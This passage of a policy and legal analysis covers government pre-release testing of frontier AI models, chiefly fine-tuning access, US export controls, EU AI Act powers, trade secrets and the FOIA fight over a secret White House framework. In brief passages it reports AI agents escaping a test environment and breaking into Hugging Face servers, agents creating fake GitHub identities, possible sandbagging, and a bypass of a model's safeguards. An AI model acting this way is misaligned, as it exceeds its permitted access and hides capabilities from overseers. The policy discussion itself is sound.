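Buying a model might give an agency a firmer basis for access, because it could negotiate fine-tuning into a purchase contract, which it could enforce, unlike most MOUs. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. However, a purchase contract might not cover unreleased models, and the agency would normally buy a model to use it rather than to find out how dangerous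 it could become.

### The framework the White House did not publish

The agencies had to finish the voluntary framework by 1 August. The White House showed it to selected companies but decided not to publish it, so most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. This scope sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold. Several officials would share the review, rather than a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This would make the results more relevant to the released product but leave less time to act on them.

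The framework would limit which employees could use a model during the 30 days, require detailed access logs, and keep the model in a high-security environment. Axios does not specify whose environment that would be or mention fine-tuning. If a government agency held a copy, it could technically fine-tune the model without the company's help. If the model stayed on the company's servers, the agency would need a fine-tuning API or help from the company's staff.

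The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Once an open-weight model is released, a government can fine-tune it without special access, but so can everyone else, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The case for fine-tuning before release is therefore strongest for open models, as OpenAI evidently recognised with gpt-oss-120b.

### How Washington made Anthropic suspend two models

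On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

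The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

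Lawyers also doubted that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

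Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy a model by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this possibility should not make access to the model a controlled release, because export rules don't treat ordinary software that way. They restrict showing a program's human-readable source code to foreigners in the United States, but not giving them the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

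Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal authority plausible. But Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public, and thought export law suited controls on model weights much better than controls on using a model through an API. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them.

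The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the equivalent of a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack in the report.

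The letter controlled who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to give the government any access, but it gave the company a strong incentive to cooperate. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and "a significant compute allocation". That is most of what a fine-tuning test needs, but Anthropic did not say that the testers could train its models. The company attributed the promises partly to nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the letter may not have been the main reason for them.

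*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though it did not issue a directive. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in early June that agencies might use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. After the restrictions on Anthropic, a company would have to consider how the government might respond if it refused a voluntary request, including one for fine-tuning access.

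### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. Most of these proposals concern evidence or emergency powers more than access to the model.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service also points to a 2025 House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that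 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

Senators were negotiating a stronger measure in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under one version, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the government could block releases, it might get access more easily, because an official could refuse to clear a model until the company allowed a proper test. The power to request proof is weaker, since the company could send its own results.

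The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025, comes closer to guaranteeing fine-tuning access. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and let the department demand materials that could include the weights. With the weights, the government could fine-tune a model without an API. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

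Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include a federal testing role but are less specific about access than the proposals above (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). That might limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it would not help anyone find out beforehand that the model was dangerous.

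### Britain's access and the American request

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. Companies let it test their models because they value its expertise, want good relations with the British government, or have publicly promised outside testing. If a company offers prompting but refuses fine-tuning, the institute can accept the offer, try to persuade the company, or go without access. The institute has said it often has no access to fine-tuning APIs, as one would expect when access is voluntary.

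In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies released the models on 22 September. *Politico*'s sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official justified it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The request came soon after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

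The administration has since reversed its position, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again give UK AISI early access without defying the administration. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, so the evidence for the change is a newspaper's report. The administration could also reverse its position again.

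The order of testing matters even if Britain eventually gets the model. If American agencies use all 30 days of their window and the company wants to release the model on day 35, UK AISI would have only five days to test it. That could be enough to run prepared prompts, but a useful fine-tuning test would be difficult. The two governments could avoid the problem by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

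Export controls could be a serious obstacle to foreign governments' access. Because UK AISI is a foreign body, the June letter would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting it use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 at all. The letter covered remote use, so this would have applied even if the weights stayed on American servers, which is the main security advantage of a fine-tuning API. Parliament could pass a law ordering a company to provide access, but the company might have to break American law to comply.

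### The European Commission's own powers

The EU AI Act gives the Commission two powers to investigate general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider, such as the results of the company's own tests. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

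The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, and only for one of two purposes. It can check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough, or it can investigate a systemic risk at EU level, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

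For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Article 92 does not name fine-tuning, but this wording is broad enough to cover a fine-tuning API, even one that the company does not sell to the public. The Commission's best argument for demanding fine-tuning access would be that prompting could not settle the question, for example because a model's low scores in biology might result from sandbagging. A company could object that a retrained model is no longer the one it sells, and no court has settled the point.

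A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable power. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it does not need to employ its own specialists in virology or model training.

Article 92 is less useful before a model's release. Many of the Act's duties apply only once a company places a model on the EU market, and both purposes for an evaluation fit a model already in use better than one still in development. A company might also release a model outside the EU first. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set out the detailed arrangements. If those rules covered fine-tuning, the handling of the training data and the deletion of the altered model, the Commission would not have to argue about each of them during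 an investigation.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The EU Code of Practice mostly concerns evaluations that companies run or commission. It gives the Commission no separate right to test a model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules, and Meta refused to sign.

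The Code is more explicit about fine-tuning than any of the American documents. It calls for companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests, and lists fine-tuning as one suitable technique, alongside better prompts and tools. Testers should also match the elicitation realistic attackers could manage. If criminals could plausibly fine-tune a stolen model, a company that tested the model only with prompts would struggle to show it had met this standard.

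That duty concerns the quality of the testing and does not entitle any particular outsider to do it. A company normally has to appoint qualified independent evaluators as well, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company cannot find anyone suitable. The company chooses the evaluators, so it could appoint UK AISI, but UK AISI could not demand the role.

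The evaluators' access must be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three access levels. Under their interpretation, which is not the Commission's, a company that promised state-of-the-art access would have to offer unfiltered fine-tuning, while one that relied on best practice would only have to offer prompting. Their interpretation would become more persuasive if several companies began offering fine-tuning, since that would help establish it as the state of the art.

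### Voluntary or compulsory access

The Trump administration and many AI companies have favoured voluntary access. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The remarks came on 29 September at the launch of a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor can check many of a company's controls without access to its models.

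The practical case for voluntary access is fairly good. Officials can change a test when a new kind of model appears, without waiting for new legislation, and NIST says CAISI drafted its agreements with this flexibility in mind. Cooperation also matters a great deal in fine-tuning, because a company forced to give access could provide a slow service with few settings and no advice, and still claim that it had obeyed the law.

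Voluntary access leaves gaps, however. The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, or that the review could be too short to identify the risks. A company can also take part in every review but refuse fine-tuning access. It has the most reason to refuse when it suspects that the result would delay a release.

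Some Democrats in Congress object to leaving the decision to companies. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes Representative Don Beyer, who criticised the June order because it "continues to allow companies to release" powerful models. Anthropic also supports binding rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the dispute over Fable 5, the company called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all leading developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in equal rules, since a careful company loses less if its competitors face the same tests.

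OpenAI's public position is narrower. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies wanted the administration to codify the review process because they disliked case-by-case decisions. Codifying the process would not necessarily make it mandatory.

Legally requiring access does not guarantee that evaluations are independent. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on its work. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluations while government agencies keep the final decision. This would work under the existing voluntary order. It would take some time, but the centres already have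 secure facilities and specialist staff, which would also make them plausible places to prepare training data for a fine-tuning test.

American policy may be moving towards placing obligations on AI developers. The White House's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models, and that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

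A law that required only "access" would leave governments arguing with companies about fine-tuning much as they do now. OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning API and Anthropic apparently no longer has one, so either could truthfully say that it had no suitable service to offer. A legal right to fine-tune would need to come with a duty to maintain a private service for government testers, and lawmakers would need to decide who pays for it.

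## Trade secrets, classified data, liability and public disclosure

A fine-tuning job combines a company's weights with a government's training examples, so the altered model contains valuable information from both. Legislators wrote most of the applicable laws without anything like this in mind. The general rules on secrecy and liability are fairly well settled, but courts have hardly begun to apply them to AI models.

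### Who owns the model, the data and the results

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process rather than a person chooses the numbers. Companies rely mainly on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Letting a government fine-tune the model would not normally end that protection if the government has a duty to keep the information confidential.

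The government's examples may have less protection. US copyright law does not cover work that federal employees write as part of their jobs. If CAISI's staff wrote 200 worked answers in virology, copyright would not stop the company from training its next model on them, so CAISI would need a contract that forbids it. In Britain, the Crown owns the copyright in civil servants' work.

It would probably be simplest for the company to own the altered model, without the right to use, study or keep it, and for the government to own the examples. Nobody can own a bare fact such as a test score, but the two sides can agree on who may publish it. A company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome result, but without any company review, the government may publish a trade secret by mistake. An agreement could give the company until a set date to request the removal of specific secrets and leave the final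 decision to the government.

### How the law protects a company's secrets

All three jurisdictions require officials to keep companies' secrets and let them refuse some requests from the public for records.

| | Duty on officials | Main exemption from public-records law | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Trade Secrets Act | Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | The law has no general balancing test |
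| UK | Duty of confidence | Sections 41 and 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Yes, directly under section 43 and through the law of confidence under section 41 |
| EU | Article 78 of the AI Act | Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 | Yes |

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Employees who do so can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but they can ask a court to block an agency's decision to release their information. The Act mainly covers federal employees, so outside virologists or programmers who help with a test should sign their own confidentiality agreements.

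FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company's filter thresholds and training settings should easily qualify.

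A model's score after fine-tuning is a harder case, because the government produced it. Courts have let agencies withhold their own documents when these would reveal what a company had supplied. But a statement that a model's virology score rose from 30% to 62% might not reveal anything the company supplied. No court appears to have decided whether an agency can withhold such a score.

A cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, would fill most of this gap. The law lets the laboratory withhold results for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had they come from the partner. It is unclear whether CAISI's unpublished testing agreements are of this type.

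UK AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request its records. The department can refuse to release what a company told it in confidence, and it has an absolute exemption for information that comes from or concerns the intelligence agencies. That would include material from the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped the institute improve its security.

### When disclosure becomes a taking of property

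The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to get its pesticides approved. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

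The outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, nobody had expressly promised secrecy, so disclosure would not be a taking. From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise by disclosing or using the data could be a taking. After that, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell pesticides. If there was a taking, Monsanto could seek money but could not have the law struck down.

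If CAISI's voluntary testing agreements promise confidentiality, they most resemble the middle period in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), although the promise in that case came from a statute. A future law that made testing a condition of selling a model, and warned companies what the government might publish, would be closer to the last period in that case. Companies could respond by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. It is debatable which of the two an AI model more closely resembles.

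If a government fine-tunes a model and keeps everything confidential, the company still has its trade secret. A claim that the test alone was a taking would therefore probably be weak, though no court has ruled on such a claim.

### When a test produces classified information

If a US agency trains a model on published virology and the model's output then describes a method that officials consider a state secret, that output is already on the company's servers, and possibly in its logs and backups.

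Executive Order 13526, which recent court rulings treat as the basis of the American classification system, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The testers' transcripts clearly qualify. The company's copy of them probably does too, because it exists only as a result of the government's test, but this argument is untested. The order probably does not cover the original weights, which the company made for itself. If so, a company could lawfully run a model on ordinary servers while its own engineers lacked permission to read what the model wrote in the test.

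Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it. A model's correct answer could therefore be restricted as soon as the model generates it. It remains uncertain whether the Constitution allows this restriction on privately produced information. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, before an appeals court ruled.

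If the training examples are classified, an agency should treat the fine-tuned model or adapter as classified from the start. The company also needs to know in advance whom to call, which logs to isolate and who may delete them if a test on unclassified servers unexpectedly produces classified information.

The company also has to learn enough to fix the problems the government finds. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration dealt with a similar problem in 2025, when they built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The agency gave Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs they were allowed to read, without sharing the classified information behind it.

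### Could a tester break the law?

Training a model to answer questions about nerve agents would breach most companies' terms of service. An ordinary customer who did this would probably lose their account and might face a claim for breach of contract. An approved tester's agreement should state that it overrides those terms, because switching off the content checks does not change what they forbid.

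Computer-misuse law is a smaller risk in the United States than it used to be. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. A customer who uploads disguised examples to a fine-tuning service therefore probably does not exceed authorised access. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can make part of a system off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

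The Act also exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. CAISI, unlike the NSA, is not an intelligence agency, so it depends more on the company's permission. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, although prosecutors could change it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a defence for such research, so written permission is important for UK AISI too.

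A company can authorise a test of its own model but not an attack on anyone else's computers. In UK AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 harmful actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. British and American computer crimes generally require knowledge or intent, and the staff had not intended these actions. It is untested whether a court would treat an agent's choices as its operator's, particularly if the operator had seen a similar incident before and changed nothing.

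A genuine tester is unlikely to break American weapons law. The main federal offences on biological and chemical weapons concern the weapons themselves and knowingly helping with them. A separate offence covers teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. British law is stricter about documents. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. An official preparing an approved test almost certainly has one. A freelance expert who kept the same information on a home computer would have a weaker defence without a letter from the institute.

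Testing is sometimes illegal even when its purpose is good, so legislators have to permit it explicitly. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Making such images is a crime, so testers would risk prosecution without legal permission.

### Who answers for a leak?

If a federal employee carelessly leaks a company's secrets, the company normally has to sue the government rather than the employee. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows such suits, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company accused the Food and Drug Administration of posting the company's trade secrets on a public website. The appeals court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets.

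Theft by a foreign intelligence service would be harder to sue over. The government could argue that the law protects its judgement about how much to spend on security, unless staff had broken a specific rule. A theft would probably not be a taking either, because the government would not have chosen to disclose anything. A company that wants compensation therefore needs an enforceable contract that sets security standards and assigns the cost of a breach, and a typical memorandum of understanding does neither.

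### Export rules for foreign governments and staff

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, so its June letter no longer stops foreign officials from using them. The unpublished White House framework may contain other limits. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unresolved in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

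Export law can also apply to the training file. Under American rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, and leading AI companies employ many foreign engineers. A file on how to produce a pathogen could contain such data. Exemptions exist for government work, but the company should check that they cover every engineer who can open the file. British export law also covers electronic transfers of controlled technology, so it could affect contractors who write examples for UK AISI and upload them to American servers. These controls generally don't cover published research, which is another reason to start with it.

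### What the US government has stopped publishing

The administration reduced what the public could learn about CAISI's work in several steps. In May 2026, for example, the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause has lasted, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' version of the story, *Staff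 at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The reports had supporters in the president's party. In June the office of Ted Budd, a Republican senator, published *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praised CAISI for showing the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones.

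On 4 August the White House discussed the framework for reviewing new models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but it did not plan to release the framework publicly (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An official had told reporters the day before that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

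### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought the text, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the review. It expressly did not seek the classified tests or thresholds that determine which models the review covers.

The White House science office released 132 pages in September, but it had blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds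 All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security. In *Accuracy in Media, Inc. v. Department of Defense* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the rule that an agency's reason suffices if it appears "logical" or "plausible". Evidence that contradicts the agency can overcome this deference. The official's August remark could be such evidence, but it may not be decisive, because the government can classify a document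 after someone requests it if senior officials follow a special procedure.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with it. A rulebook that officials wrote themselves does not seem to fit that description.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice and some presidential communications. Protect Democracy has a good argument that a finished policy is no longer advice, and that a document shown to outside companies is no longer internal. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that papers exchanged with outsiders who had their own interests at stake were not internal. In 2013, a district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive, partly because officials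 had circulated it widely within the government.

The government's case for withholding the messages about trusted partners looks stronger. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and customer lists are a standard example of commercial information under Exemption 4.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November. Even if Protect Democracy wins completely, the main question about fine-tuning might remain unanswered, because a seven-page framework may not specify whether testers can train a model, and CAISI's agreements and test results are not part of the case.

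### Security and public accountability

Secrecy has benefits in this kind of testing. If a government published the exact score at which a model needs review, a company could train its model to fall just below it. If it published the examples that removed a model's refusals, thieves who later stole the weights would not have to work out their own. Companies may also share more about their weaknesses if they trust the government to keep that information secret.

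These reasons for secrecy apply mainly to test questions, training examples and unfixed flaws. They are much weaker reasons to hide who runs a review, what access the government can request or how a company can challenge a decision. Protect Democracy argues that without this information Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review it, and companies cannot know why they were excluded. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has used its regulatory power to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies before.

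People who disagree about regulation have made similar complaints. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called the review "de facto licensing", and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question it. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with apparent government approval. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

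Protect Democracy also cites a case where detailed disclosure was possible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Other testers could learn from the failure within about six weeks. The comparison is imperfect because these reports described an attack that had already happened rather than a weakness that anyone could still exploit.

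Fine-tuning strengthens the case for publishing at least some details of each test. When a government announces that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, readers need to know whether testers fine-tuned the model or only prompted it, and whether the company refused any access the testers requested. Publishing these facts would do little to help an attacker.

The companies could publish some of this information instead. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, though they can redact trade secrets and material whose release would threaten security. The law does not require them to say whether those evaluators could fine-tune the model.
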